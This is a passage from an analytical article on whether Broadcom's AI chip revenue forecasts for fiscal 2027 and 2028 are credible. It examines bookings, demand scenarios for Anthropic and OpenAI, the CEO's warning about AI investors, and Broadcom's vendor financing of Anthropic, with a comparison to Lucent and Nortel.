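Bookings, the orders that customers place during a period, are the next best evidence. In the quarter to May 2026, Broadcom booked more than $30 billion of AI semiconductors and shipped $10.8 billion, so customers ordered nearly three times as much as they received. In June, Sur asked whether the backlog through the end of fiscal 2027 had reached $200 billion. Tan did not confirm it, and gave no new figure for AI bookings or backlog in September.

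The published figures give a rough minimum for orders beyond fiscal 2026. The December backlog of $73 billion plus the $30 billion that Broadcom booked in the second quarter comes to $103 billion. Subtracting the $58 billion of revenue expected for fiscal 2026 leaves about $45 billion of orders for later years, provided that no customer has cancelled. That is about 40% of the forecast for fiscal 2027, or 13% of the forecast for both years. The real total is almost certainly higher, because the calculation leaves out orders from every other quarter.

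Contracts such as OpenAI's may commit a customer to buying chips before it places a detailed order. Tan described the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 as a contractual commitment within a larger agreement for 10 gigawatts by 2029, but he did not describe the rest of the agreement that way. Broadcom has not disclosed what OpenAI would owe if it took its chips late or not at all, so it is difficult to say how binding even the 2027 commitment is.

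Anthropic's 5 gigawatts for 2027 are less firm, because they depend on its commercial success. Anthropic will want the chips with or without a contract if it is growing quickly, but it may be able to take fewer if it is in trouble.

For 2028, Tan spoke mostly of "line of sight", which means that Broadcom can see where demand should come from, without necessarily having an order. He used the phrase for Anthropic's 10 gigawatts and OpenAI's 5, and he has not announced an order for the last 2 of Meta's 3. These 17 gigawatts are more than half of the 30 in the two-year plan. Of the 21.3 gigawatts planned for the labs, 1.3 have what Tan calls a contractual commitment, 5 have a conditional agreement, and 15 are expectations for 2028.

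Broadcom's supply is more certain than demand for its chips. The company said it had secured what it needed to meet both forecasts, and suppliers usually want purchase commitments in return. Its inventory of parts and unsold products had already grown from $2.3 billion in November 2025 to $4.5 billion in August 2026. If customers bought less than planned, Broadcom could be left with chips and memory that it had agreed to buy and could not quickly sell.

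### If the two AI labs bought half as much

Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI each bought half of what Tan expects in 2027 and 2028, and that every other customer kept to its plan. The loss can be estimated from Rasgon's gigawatts, on four assumptions:

- Each gigawatt brings Broadcom the same revenue, whoever buys it.
- Calendar years and fiscal years match.
- No other customer takes the chips that the labs leave.
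- The revenue forecasts correspond to the full 10 and 20 gigawatts.

Only some of the networking goes to the labs, so the two estimates below handle it differently. The first allocates all AI revenue, including networking, in proportion to gigawatts. The second keeps networking revenue fixed at 30% of the original forecast.

| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast AI revenue | $115bn | $230bn |
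| The labs' share of planned gigawatts | 63% | 75% |
| Loss if networking falls too | $36bn | $86bn |
| Loss if networking is unaffected | $25bn | $60bn |
| AI revenue left | $79bn to $90bn | $144bn to $170bn |

The first estimate for fiscal 2027 is half of about $72 billion, which is 63% of $115 billion. Over the two years, Broadcom would lose $86 billion to $122 billion in AI revenue, or 25% to 36% of the forecast. Its AI revenue would still grow every year and would be at least twice as high in fiscal 2028 as in fiscal 2026. But at the semiconductor division's current operating margin of 61%, and with Broadcom's present tax rate and share count, the lost revenue in fiscal 2028 would cut $6 to $9 from the $30 of earnings per share that Tan has promised to exceed.

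The fourth assumption matters most. If a gigawatt is worth at least $20 billion, as Tan said, Broadcom could lose half of the labs' purchases and still exceed its forecast in both years, provided the remaining sites were ready on time. If those sites were also built late, the loss would be closer to the figures in the table. Outsiders cannot tell which case is more likely until Broadcom explains why Rasgon's price per gigawatt differs from Tan's.

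Broadcom might also find other buyers for some of the chips. Google could probably use TPUs that Anthropic did not want, since it designed them and is short of compute. Jalapeño would be harder to sell to another buyer. Tan said it could run other companies' models, but OpenAI had it built for its own, and a rival lab would need new software and a reason to rely on a competitor's chip.

### Orders since October

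Neither Broadcom nor its four main customers appear to have announced a cut to these chip plans since Tan spoke in Singapore on 12 October. Broadcom has not changed its revenue forecasts either. Its shares closed at $327.08 on 30 November, according to EconoTimes, about 9% below their price just after the September results.

The results on 9 December will show whether Broadcom's AI revenue reached $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter. They may reveal little about the longer-term forecasts, because Thuener said in September that the company did not intend to update them every quarter. A new bookings figure would be more useful, especially if Broadcom said how much was for delivery in fiscal 2028.

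## Whether the warning contradicts the forecasts: three answers

Tan's warning does not strictly contradict Broadcom's forecasts, because many investors could misunderstand AI companies while Broadcom still sells $230 billion of AI chips and networking equipment in fiscal 2028. It is harder to tell whether Broadcom is less likely to meet those forecasts if Tan is right about investors, AI labs and capital.

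Some commentators say that Tan was criticising investors and had no doubts about demand for chips. Others say that Broadcom gets paid whatever happens to those investors. A third group thinks that Broadcom can only meet its forecasts if investors and lenders keep funding the labs, and that Broadcom has itself become one of the lenders. Few of them compared the remarks directly with the forecasts, and some spoke before the panel took place, so they often give only part of an argument.

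### Tan criticised investors, not demand

Rich Privorotsky, a Goldman Sachs trader, complained that the press had taken the remarks out of context. His reason, he told MarketWatch, was that Broadcom and Intel had "reaffirmed exceptionally strong demand for another 2-3 years, potentially through 2030".

This view distinguishes between a company's shares and its orders. If a share is already priced for sales to triple, an investor can lose money when sales only double. Tan could therefore think investors' expectations were extreme and still expect Broadcom's revenue to double each year.

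The forecasts end in October 2028, so even the short end of Privorotsky's range would cover them. Broadcom had also set its forecasts below what customers asked for, so demand could weaken somewhat before affecting sales.

Other evidence supports this reading. 박 pointed out that neither chief executive predicted an immediate fall in demand for AI chips. Intel disclosed in September that it could fill only half of its orders, according to Deutscher, so the shortage was not limited to Broadcom's products. Tan also defended his forecasts that month, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that the AI industry deliberately slow its progress. Insider Monkey's *Our Targets Haven’t Changed* reported Tan's reply that Broadcom's targets had not changed.

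This answer accounts for Tan's criticism of investors, but not for his doubts about whether the labs' business customers, who help pay for the chips, were getting much for their money. *The problem with AI buyers (and investors)* (Nusca, 2026) reports that he compared those customers to a child who wastes $10 of arcade tokens, then added, "That's what's happening in enterprises today." That remark is hard to interpret as a comment about share prices.

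Nusca's newsletter compared Tan's concern with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. About one in five said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. These are respondents' own impressions, and companies may need time to turn saved hours into profit. But some customers are already limiting their use of AI. The newsletter reported that Accenture, another consulting firm, would limit spending on Anthropic's Claude to $29 a month per employee.

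Privorotsky's side can reply that disappointed customers would take time to affect Broadcom. While compute is scarce, a lab could lose some pilot projects and still want every chip it could get. 李 wrote that Tan remained optimistic about demand over the next two or three years. Labs also buy compute to train future models, and that spending doesn't depend directly on this year's customers. OpenAI expects to spend more than $25 billion on training in 2026, according to Osmonbekov, or about half of its annualized revenue in September.

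However, strong demand protects Broadcom from disappointed customers only while investors cover the labs' losses. Privorotsky was right that Tan did not withdraw his view of demand, and Tan did not lower Broadcom's forecasts in the published quotations. But the forecasts depend on whether customers can pay for the chips they want, which Privorotsky's argument does not address.

### A supplier keeps its payment even if investors lose

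The Business Index's *Broadcom’s CEO Calls AI Investors Gamblers While Profiting From Their Bets* (2026) gave the second answer, that if AI investors are in a casino, Tan is on "the house side of the table". Osmonbekov similarly wrote that Broadcom can profit from selling chips, while the labs must still find enough paying customers to cover their costs.

The argument is that suppliers and shareholders earn their money differently. Broadcom's buyers owe the agreed price for its chips whether or not the lab using them ever makes a profit. The lab's shareholders can claim only what remains after it pays its suppliers, staff and lenders. A supplier can therefore do well in an industry where most shareholders lose money, and its chief executive can say that those shareholders are gambling without casting doubt on his own sales.

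Suppose a lab raises $100 from investors. It spends $30 on Broadcom chips and $70 on staff, electricity and research, and then fails. The investors lose their $100, but Broadcom keeps the $30. At its semiconductor division's current operating margin of 61%, about $18 of that is profit.

The lab had also planned to buy $60 of chips the following year, twice as much as before, in line with Broadcom's forecast that its AI revenue will double. Now Broadcom doesn't get that order. It may already have agreed to buy the wafers and memory for it, which would cost about $20 at the usual 33 cents per dollar of sales. If Broadcom could not cancel or reuse them, it would lose slightly more than it had earned on the first order.

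Investors' losses therefore can't affect revenue that Broadcom has already collected, but they could still reduce the revenue in its forecasts. Osmonbekov put Broadcom's AI revenue since late 2023 at about $68 billion. The forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 add up to $345 billion, about five times as much. The comparison with a casino owner fits the $68 billion, apart from any unpaid customer bills, but is of little use for the forecast revenue.

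*Broadcom Falls 4% as CEO Hock Tan's Capital Warning Hangs Over AI* (Moadel, 2026) gives reasons to expect the future revenue as well. Customers commit to custom chips years in advance, and one remark at a conference doesn't change those commitments. A new design also takes years to develop, so replacing Broadcom would be expensive. These are good reasons to expect a financially healthy customer to stay, but they don't apply to one that runs out of money.

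Moadel also gave the case against, in which a customer with less funding might spread its purchases over a longer period without canceling any. Nvidia could make up for this more easily than Broadcom because it has many buyers.

Even a modest delay would matter because Broadcom expects such steep growth. If AI revenue grows steadily enough to meet both forecasts, it will be about $34 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2027 and $76 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028. If every delivery slipped by three months, the $76 billion quarter would move into fiscal 2029 and the $34 billion quarter would move into fiscal 2028. AI revenue in fiscal 2028 would then be about $188 billion, $42 billion below the forecast, even if no customer cancelled an order.

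Google and Meta, however, can pay for their own chips, and if one lab failed, its users might move to another lab that would then need more compute. The timing may also favour Broadcom, because it will already have sold the chips in its forecasts if trouble comes after October 2028. In an October 2025 interview with CNBC, reported by Insider Monkey, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said he expected an "air pocket" for AI shares at some point, but no major decline soon. He thought recent deals showed the boom could last longer.

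But a surviving lab might buy Nvidia's chips instead, and Rasgon gave his view a year before Tan's warning. Broadcom has profited as a supplier to a boom that may end badly for investors. Being a supplier makes the forecasts safe only if the labs also stay in business and keep finding money for chips until late 2028.

### The forecasts depend on continued funding for the labs

Wolf Richter, the financial blogger who thought the gambling comparison contained an essential truth, said that the labs' business model, how other businesses would profit from AI, and the return on AI infrastructure all remained uncertain. He called financing all of this "the biggest constraint". He did not mention Broadcom's forecasts in these remarks, but his points make up much of the argument that the forecasts and the warning conflict.

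OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of Broadcom's planned growth and depend on outside money to buy its chips, so a shortage of capital would reduce orders where Broadcom expects them to grow most.

Two financiers had made related points before he spoke. On 1 October, Reuters reported that Broadcom had agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of a five-year lease of TPU capacity. Robert Leitao, managing partner of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, said there seemed to be "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies (presumably Anthropic and OpenAI) earning enough to support all the financing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said that Nvidia was using a massive amount of its balance sheet and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Both comments appear in KSL's copy of the Reuters article, *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease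 its chips*.

Leitao was describing how much depends on a small number of borrowers. Goldberg's point about competition also complicates the forecasts. If Broadcom has to lend to keep up with Nvidia, some of its expected sales may depend on its own willingness to take risks.

Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, asked whether the loan guarantees revenue or quietly shifts the borrower's risk to Broadcom's shareholders. It could do both, because a loan makes a sale more likely, but the seller loses money if the customer cannot repay.

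In a variation on the $100 example, the lab borrows the $30 for its chips and Broadcom guarantees the loan. The lab fails before it has repaid anything, and the lender can resell the chips for only $10. Broadcom then pays the lender the missing $20, so it keeps only $10 of the $30 it had already received, about what the chips cost to make. It also loses next year's $60 order, as before.

Broadcom's actual promises are more limited than this. In October it helped arrange $63 billion of financing for Anthropic's chips and agreed to cover some of the risk that the equipment would lose value. *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (황, 2026) reports that Broadcom's support matched the size of the senior loans, about $43.5 billion, but that the company did not disclose when it would have to pay or how much it could lose.

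Credit rating agencies have treated these promises as a real but manageable risk. S&P Global Ratings said Broadcom's guarantee in an earlier Anthropic deal, in June, would be mildly negative for its credit, 张 reported in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*. Moody's later warned that several large financings in a short time could increase the risk, 황 wrote. In *Wall Street’s New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk*, Duprey (2026) thought the risk could spread beyond technology companies. None of these assessments is a prediction that Anthropic or OpenAI will fail.

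One of the two main objections to the idea of a conflict is that Tan may have been talking about different investors from those who fund the labs. People who trade chip shares may know little about AI, but the labs have raised much of their money from investment firms and large companies that can study their accounts. The two groups will overlap more once the labs list their shares, as Anthropic was preparing to do in October. Tan's warning about capital still applies to both groups, since even well-informed lenders can decide they have lent enough.

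The other objection is that funding continued. The $63 billion deal was announced on 26 October, two weeks after the panel, with Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone providing or arranging the funds. Sirois (2026), in *Broadcom's $63B Anthropic Deal Could Be The One*, wrote that it gave Broadcom "a funded customer" for its most ambitious forecast yet. If AI revenue tracks planned gigawatts, Anthropic would provide about $58 billion of Broadcom's revenue in fiscal 2027, and the deal could pay for all of it.

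It would not go nearly as far the following year. On the same basis, the two labs would have to provide about $245 billion of revenue over fiscal 2027 and 2028, roughly four times the size of the deal. Broadcom also backed the senior loans, so the lenders' decision does not show that they would have offered as much on Anthropic's credit alone.

The share price is weak evidence of how seriously investors took the problem. During trading on 16 October, Broadcom and Marvell, which also designs custom AI chips, were both down about 4%, while the chip fund SOXX was down 2.7%. Moadel linked the difference to Tan's warning about capital. But Broadcom had fallen less than the fund on 12 October, the day Tan gave the warning.

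This evidence suggests shared exposure rather than a conflict. A shortage of capital would reduce Broadcom's future orders, and if it caused a lab to fail, Broadcom might also have to make payments on chips it had already sold.

### Why Tan might have given the warning

Tan may have wanted to lower expectations for Broadcom's own shares. His complaint about extreme expectations fits what happened in June, when the shares fell by about 14% after he left his forecasts unchanged, according to Invezz (2026). Ben Bajarin, chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies, said that nothing in the earlier estimate had slowed down and that Broadcom just "didn't raise it". Blayne Curtis of Jefferies raised his share price target from $500 to $550 in response to the results.

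The fall in June and Curtis's target are facts, but the idea that Tan was trying to manage the share price is conjecture, and his other actions fit it poorly. A month before the panel, he forecast that AI revenue would double two years running, which would be odd if he wanted investors to expect less. According to a headline linked in 张's article, he also said in June that he never cares about the share price, though a chief executive might say that whether or not it was true.

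Tan's pay gives him a different incentive. Rasgon said in the 2025 interview that the rewards for staying at Broadcom until 2030 were "all around AI revenues". Tan therefore stands to gain if investors keep funding the labs, and warning that many investors don't know what they are doing seems unlikely to help. People are usually more believable when they say something that could cost them money. This argument is weaker if the Hong Kong Economic Journal's version of the casino remark is correct, because telling investors not to sell in a panic would serve his interests.

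Tan may also have stressed capital because Broadcom was offering to help supply it. 张, citing a person who had spoken with Broadcom executives, reported that in March 2026 Tan was wary of using the company's balance sheet to guarantee customers' debt. By June he had changed his mind, partly, 张 wrote, because of pressure from Nvidia, which was already financing its customers. If money is harder to find than chips, a supplier that can arrange loans has an advantage over one that can't. Brady (2026) had made a similar point about competition in AI in *The AI race may be decided by financing*, three days before the panel.

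Tan may have been promoting Broadcom's financing business or preparing shareholders for more guarantees, but nobody has published evidence that he intended either. Broadcom is also trying to raise more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips, and it would not obviously benefit from telling lenders that capital was scarce.

The simplest explanation is that Tan said what he thought. Broadcom's own fundraising gave him good reason to worry about capital. Broadcom is also a creditor of the AI labs, so it would benefit if they found customers who earned something from AI and kept paying for it. Tan's motives mainly affect how much weight to give his impressions, such as his view that much of the labs' business revenue comes from pilots, but they are not evidence of whether the labs will be able to pay.

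### What the answers depend on

The answers differ on three factual questions. The first is who bears the loss if a lab fails. Broadcom resembles a casino owner only to the extent that outside lenders and investors take the loss, and its guarantees make the comparison less accurate.

The second question is whether the labs can earn enough from their customers to pay for their chips. If they can, Tan's doubts about pilot projects and training costs matter much less to the forecasts. If they can't, the third question becomes urgent: will investors and lenders keep supplying capital for long enough, and on terms the labs can afford?

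## How Broadcom finances its customers, and who loses if one fails

By the end of October 2026, Broadcom had backed two chip purchases for Anthropic, worth $35 billion and $63 billion. It had also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion and was discussing similar financing for OpenAI. If Anthropic failed, its shareholders and the lowest-ranking lenders would lose money first, followed by Broadcom. The banks and investors that hold the safest debt would lose money only if Broadcom could not pay.

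This is usually called vendor financing. A seller lends to its customers, or guarantees their debts, so that they can buy its products. The seller gains sales it might not otherwise make, but takes on some of the risk that a lender would normally take.

### How a chip lease works

In both of the large deals, a special-purpose vehicle owns the equipment and owes the debt. The process has five steps:

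1. The vehicle borrows money from banks and investment firms.
2. It buys chips and networking equipment made with Broadcom's technology.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic.
4. It uses Anthropic's lease payments to repay the lenders.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the equipment or lease it to someone else. Broadcom covers some or all of what the lenders are still owed.

First-lien (senior) lenders have the first claim on money from the equipment. Second-lien (junior) lenders get what is left, so they take more risk and charge more interest.

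Broadcom's promise to cover a shortfall, called residual value support, applies only to the senior debt, so those lenders can rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. Broadcom kept its A- rating after the June deal, according to *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026). That is three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, and rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers fairly safe. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Broadcom's support had earned the senior debt an investment-grade rating and so reduced the cost of borrowing. The rating also widens the choice of lenders, because many insurers and pension funds can hold only a limited amount of riskier debt.

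### The $35 billion deal in June

On 9 June, Apollo (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform, a financing platform with Broadcom and Blackstone meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of compute for AI labs by the end of 2028. The first deal covered just over 1 gigawatt for Anthropic, at sites run with the data centre company Fluidstack. Quartz (2026) reported the terms of the debt, citing Bloomberg.

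| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

The debt comes to $34.5 billion. The vehicle also raised some equity, which may account for the rest of the $35 billion.

The interest rates give a rough idea of what Broadcom's support is worth. The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less than the B notes, which saves about $660 million a year on $24 billion. Some of that difference arises because the A2 lenders would be repaid before the B lenders even without Broadcom's support. The support is therefore worth less than $660 million a year on those notes, but probably still a great deal.

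If the saving reaches Anthropic through lower lease payments, it works like a discount on Broadcom's chips, except that Broadcom takes on risk instead of cutting its price.

In its quarterly report for the period to 3 May, Broadcom said it made the deal on 8 June, arranging for an investor partner to take on agreements to buy racks of AI chips and lease them to a customer. Broadcom agreed to back the customer's lease payments over five-year terms. Its exposure will grow as the racks come into use, to a maximum of $29 billion, and shrink as the customer pays.

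That maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of notes Broadcom backs, perhaps because Anthropic will have started paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive.

If the customer defaults, Broadcom can have the racks sold or take over the lease. If it takes over the lease, it can look for another user and avoid selling in a bad market, but it has to make the payments in the meantime. According to Quartz, if Anthropic stops paying and a sale does not raise enough, Broadcom must cover everything still owed on the A1 and A2 notes.

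Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, described the platform as providing committed capital over several years. That commitment makes it harder for lenders to withdraw if they lose confidence in AI, so the chip orders the money pays for are more secure.

### The $63 billion deal in October

The second deal was smaller than Broadcom had first discussed. In August it was considering $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt for Anthropic and other unnamed companies, according to *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026). By early October the plan was $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, all to support Anthropic. Blackstone's funds had committed to half of the junior debt, 龙 reported.

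The lenders announced the final version of the financing on 26 October (Broadcom, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*, 2026). A new special-purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's XPUs and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt. Blackstone is the only provider of the "committed portion" of the second-lien debt, a phrase that suggests some of that debt did not yet have a lender.

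The first-lien debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a copy of a Reuters report. Broadcom's support matches that amount. Neither company has announced any Broadcom support for the other $19.5 billion.

In the June deal, Broadcom backed about 87% of the debt. Junior (B) lenders held the other 13%, so they would absorb the first $4.5 billion of losses before Broadcom had to pay. In the October deal, the junior lenders' share rose to about 31%, which gives Broadcom more protection on each dollar of equipment. But the October deal is so much bigger that Broadcom's possible losses still grew.

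Broadcom also reported the deal to US regulators the next day. It filed the report under the heading for direct financial obligations and certain off-balance-sheet obligations, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). The terms of the support are not public, but it probably works much as it did in June.

The two guarantees cover different equipment, so adding their limits is reasonable and gives a total of $72.5 billion. Broadcom is unlikely to owe that much at any one time, because Anthropic should have paid off part of the June lease before all the October equipment is in use.

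### The $42 billion of convertible notes

Broadcom's direct loans to Anthropic would be convertible notes, which the holder can exchange for Anthropic shares. Anthropic disclosed the terms in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom may name a financing partner, so it might not provide all the money itself. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its listing.

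The notes would help Anthropic pay for a five-year lease of TPU capacity that will cost $125.2 billion, or about $25 billion a year. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount available under the notes and spread it evenly over the lease, Broadcom or its partner would lend it about $8.4 billion a year towards the payments.

In April 2026, Anthropic deposited cash in a restricted account as security for Broadcom, and it may have to add more. The article does not give the amount.

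The $42 billion of notes and the $42 billion of senior debt in the early October plan are separate obligations. Anthropic would owe the notes to Broadcom or its partner. The special-purpose vehicle owes the senior debt to outside lenders, and Broadcom pays only if there is a shortfall. The senior debt had grown to $43.5 billion by the time the deal was announced.

The October deal and the $125.2 billion lease may still overlap. Both help Anthropic obtain computing capacity from 2027 under its expanded agreement with Broadcom and Google, which Broadcom disclosed in April. The published accounts do not show whether the lease covers the equipment in the October deal.

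Suppose it does, and Anthropic borrows $8 billion through the notes to make lease payments, all of which the vehicle uses to repay senior debt. Anthropic then owes Broadcom $8 billion more, but Broadcom guarantees $8 billion less of the vehicle's debt, so its total exposure is the same. In reality, some of each lease payment would go to interest and the junior lenders, so Broadcom's exposure would rise, but by less than $8 billion.

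Adding the notes to the guarantees would therefore probably exaggerate what Broadcom could lose. Ignoring them would be just as wrong, because they would change the kind of risk Broadcom takes. A guarantee is backed by the value of the chips, while the notes depend mainly on Anthropic itself and on the restricted cash. The notes would be worth more than the guarantee if Anthropic did well, since Broadcom could take shares, and less if Anthropic went bankrupt.

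### What Anthropic told investors about the risks

Anthropic said in the prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financing partner created "potential conflicts of interest", which might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It also warned that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could limit how much computing power Anthropic could get.

Broadcom gains as a supplier when Anthropic orders more chips, even if it orders more than it can safely afford, but as a creditor it gains when Anthropic is cautious and saves its cash for debt payments. If Anthropic got into difficulty, this conflict could lead Broadcom either to hold back new chips until it had received more security, or to lend more than it otherwise would to keep a large customer in business. Broadcom also supplies Google and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic for customers and chips.

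Anthropic also disclosed that some defaults, including missed payments and breaches of other terms of the agreement, could make a large part of its lease payments due immediately. If payments on the $125.2 billion lease were equal, about $100 billion would remain after one year. Few companies could pay even a large part of that at short notice.

The notes might not help, because the same default would limit Anthropic's ability to borrow through them. This protects Broadcom from having to lend billions to a customer that has already failed to pay, but it could also cut Anthropic off from the money during a temporary cash shortage, making the shortage harder to survive.

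### The talks over OpenAI's chips

Broadcom has discussed raising money for OpenAI's chips too, but the size of the deal is unclear. On 8 October Bloomberg reported preliminary talks about roughly $30 billion of debt. According to 龙, people familiar with the plans said no formal process had begun and the terms could change. By the time of the Singapore panel, the *Wall Street Journal* had put the figure at more than $50 billion.

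The reported figures may differ because one covers the first stage of a larger plan, because the larger one includes equity as well as debt, or because the plan grew. Neither Broadcom nor OpenAI appears to have announced a completed deal by early December.

Broadcom's risk will depend as much on the terms as on the amount. If Broadcom supports the senior debt, it will probably take more risk per dollar than it does with Anthropic, because Jalapeño would be harder than a TPU to pass on to another user. Lenders might therefore expect a lower resale price and ask Broadcom to cover more of the debt.

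### If Anthropic stopped paying in the second year

The October deal can be used to work out who would lose in a default. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- The vehicle spends all $63 billion on equipment and puts it into use at the same time.
- It borrows $43.5 billion from first-lien lenders and $19.5 billion from second-lien lenders.
- Anthropic makes every payment in the first year and none after that.
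- The vehicle repays a fifth of the first-lien debt in the first year and none of the second-lien debt.
- Broadcom covers whatever the first-lien lenders are still owed after a sale, as it would in the June deal.
- Interest, legal costs and the restricted cash are left out.

When Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle owes $34.8 billion to the first-lien lenders and $19.5 billion to the second-lien lenders. The table shows what happens at different resale prices.

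| Resale price, as a share of cost | Money from the sale | Loss to second-lien lenders | Payment by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $44.1bn | $10.2bn | Nothing |
| 50% | $31.5bn | $19.5bn | $3.3bn |
| 30% | $18.9bn | $19.5bn | $15.9bn |
| 10% | $6.3bn | $19.5bn | $28.5bn |

In all of these cases, the first-lien lenders lose nothing as long as Broadcom pays, while Anthropic's shareholders would probably lose most or all of their money. A company that could not pay for its computing would be worth little to them.

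Broadcom pays only if the equipment sells for less than about 55% of its cost. Many companies write off servers over five or six years, which would leave about 80% of the value after one year. Resale at 30% of cost therefore assumes a very weak market or a chip that has quickly become outdated.

At 30%, Broadcom's payment of $15.9 billion would be large but manageable. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow of $13.7 billion for the quarter to August, so the payment would equal about 15 weeks of free cash flow at that quarter's pace. At 10%, the payment would equal about six months of free cash flow.

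The June deal would add to Broadcom's bill, since Anthropic would probably stop paying for that equipment too. If Anthropic's earlier payments had reduced Broadcom's exposure on the deal from $29 billion to $20 billion, and the $35 billion of equipment also sold for 30% of its cost, Broadcom would pay another $9.5 billion, for a total of $25.4 billion.

The notes could add as much as $8.4 billion to the total if Anthropic had used them for a third of its first-year lease payments and Broadcom had lent all the money and recovered none of it. That would bring the total to about $34 billion, slightly more than Broadcom's free cash flow for the first nine months of fiscal 2026.

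Broadcom would already have earned a profit on the chips. If all $63 billion in the October deal went to Broadcom, and it earned the semiconductor division's current operating margin of 61%, its profit before tax would be about $38 billion, enough to cover a guarantee payment of $28.5 billion. At a margin of 45%, which may be more realistic for custom accelerators, the payment would cancel out the profit.

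So losses on the existing guarantees would be more likely to offset Broadcom's past profits than to ruin the company. The lost orders could cost it more. Anthropic might bring in about $58 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027, which would yield roughly $35 billion of operating profit at the division's average margin. Broadcom would lose that profit again every year after that unless it found other buyers.

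### Why these losses would probably come together

In practice, the resale price is linked to Anthropic's failure, though the example treats them as independent. Lenders call this link wrong-way risk, meaning that the collateral loses value just when the lender needs it.

If a lab failed because businesses were spending less on AI than it had expected, other labs would also be short of customers and have less reason to buy used chips. A shortage of capital would also reduce demand for used chips, because potential buyers would struggle to borrow.

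The default would also put a great deal of equipment on the market at once. Only a few companies could run gigawatts of TPUs, and they would know the lenders wanted to sell. Broadcom's next generation of chips could also do the same work with less electricity, so a buyer short of power might not want the old ones even at a low price.

If an AI lab failed, Broadcom would lose that lab's future orders and perhaps those of others. It already relied heavily on a few buyers before most of its planned growth. In its report for the quarter ending in May, Broadcom said its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue and that losing any one of them could seriously harm it.

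Anthropic's failure would be less damaging if it had lost its customers to OpenAI or Google. The winner would need more compute, and Anthropic's chips would already be installed in buildings with power. The equipment might then sell for well over 55% of its cost, in which case Broadcom would pay nothing on the October deal. Broadcom could also make up for most of the lost orders if the winner used its chips.

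The guarantees are therefore most dangerous to Broadcom in an industry-wide slump, when it would also be least able to replace the lost sales.

### How Nvidia's approach differs

Nvidia also helps its customers pay for chips. In September 2025, for example, it agreed to buy computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under an initial order worth $6.3 billion. The agreement protects CoreWeave and its lenders if other customers buy too little.

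In August 2026 Nvidia announced a newer financing plan, a platform with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aims to raise more than $500 billion over the long term. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the financial firms were meant to judge the value of the equipment for themselves. Broadcom, by contrast, takes on part of the risk that its chips will lose value.

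The difference may come partly from the products. Thousands of companies can use an Nvidia GPU, so lenders have more reason to expect they could find another buyer. A custom chip has fewer possible users, so lenders may want its maker to share the risk. If so, vendor financing offsets some of the price advantage that Tan claims for XPUs, because a chip that costs half as much may also need a guarantee from the seller.

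It is too early to say that Nvidia's method is safer for Nvidia. The $500 billion is a target, and Nvidia could face pressure to offer guarantees if investors became more cautious. Nvidia also owns shares in some of its customers, and those shares would lose value in the same slump.

### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Vendor financing has gone badly wrong before. In the late 1990s, new telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and equipment makers lent them money to buy switches and other hardware. Many borrowers failed in 2001 and 2002.

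Lucent, the largest American telecom equipment maker, had about $8 billion in customer loans, guarantees and undrawn credit in September 2000. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to WinStar, which supplied wireless internet connections to offices. When WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent had about $700 million at risk. Another company later bought WinStar's main assets for about $42.5 million.

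Lucent's annual reports show charges of about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans over fiscal 2001 and 2002. Its annual revenue fell by much more, from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $12 billion in fiscal 2002, excluding businesses it had separated from. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had less customer financing, roughly $3 billion, but its revenue still fell from about $30 billion in 2000 to less than $11 billion in 2002.

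The bad loans made things worse, but both companies suffered mainly because their customers stopped ordering. The default example suggests that lost orders would also be the main harm to Broadcom.

| | Lucent, fiscal 2000 | Broadcom, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for customers | About $8bn | Up to $72.5bn, excluding the notes |
| Annual revenue | About $29bn | About $106bn, including the fourth-quarter forecast |
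| Support as a share of revenue | 28% | 68% |
| Free cash flow | Negative | $31.9bn in the first nine months |

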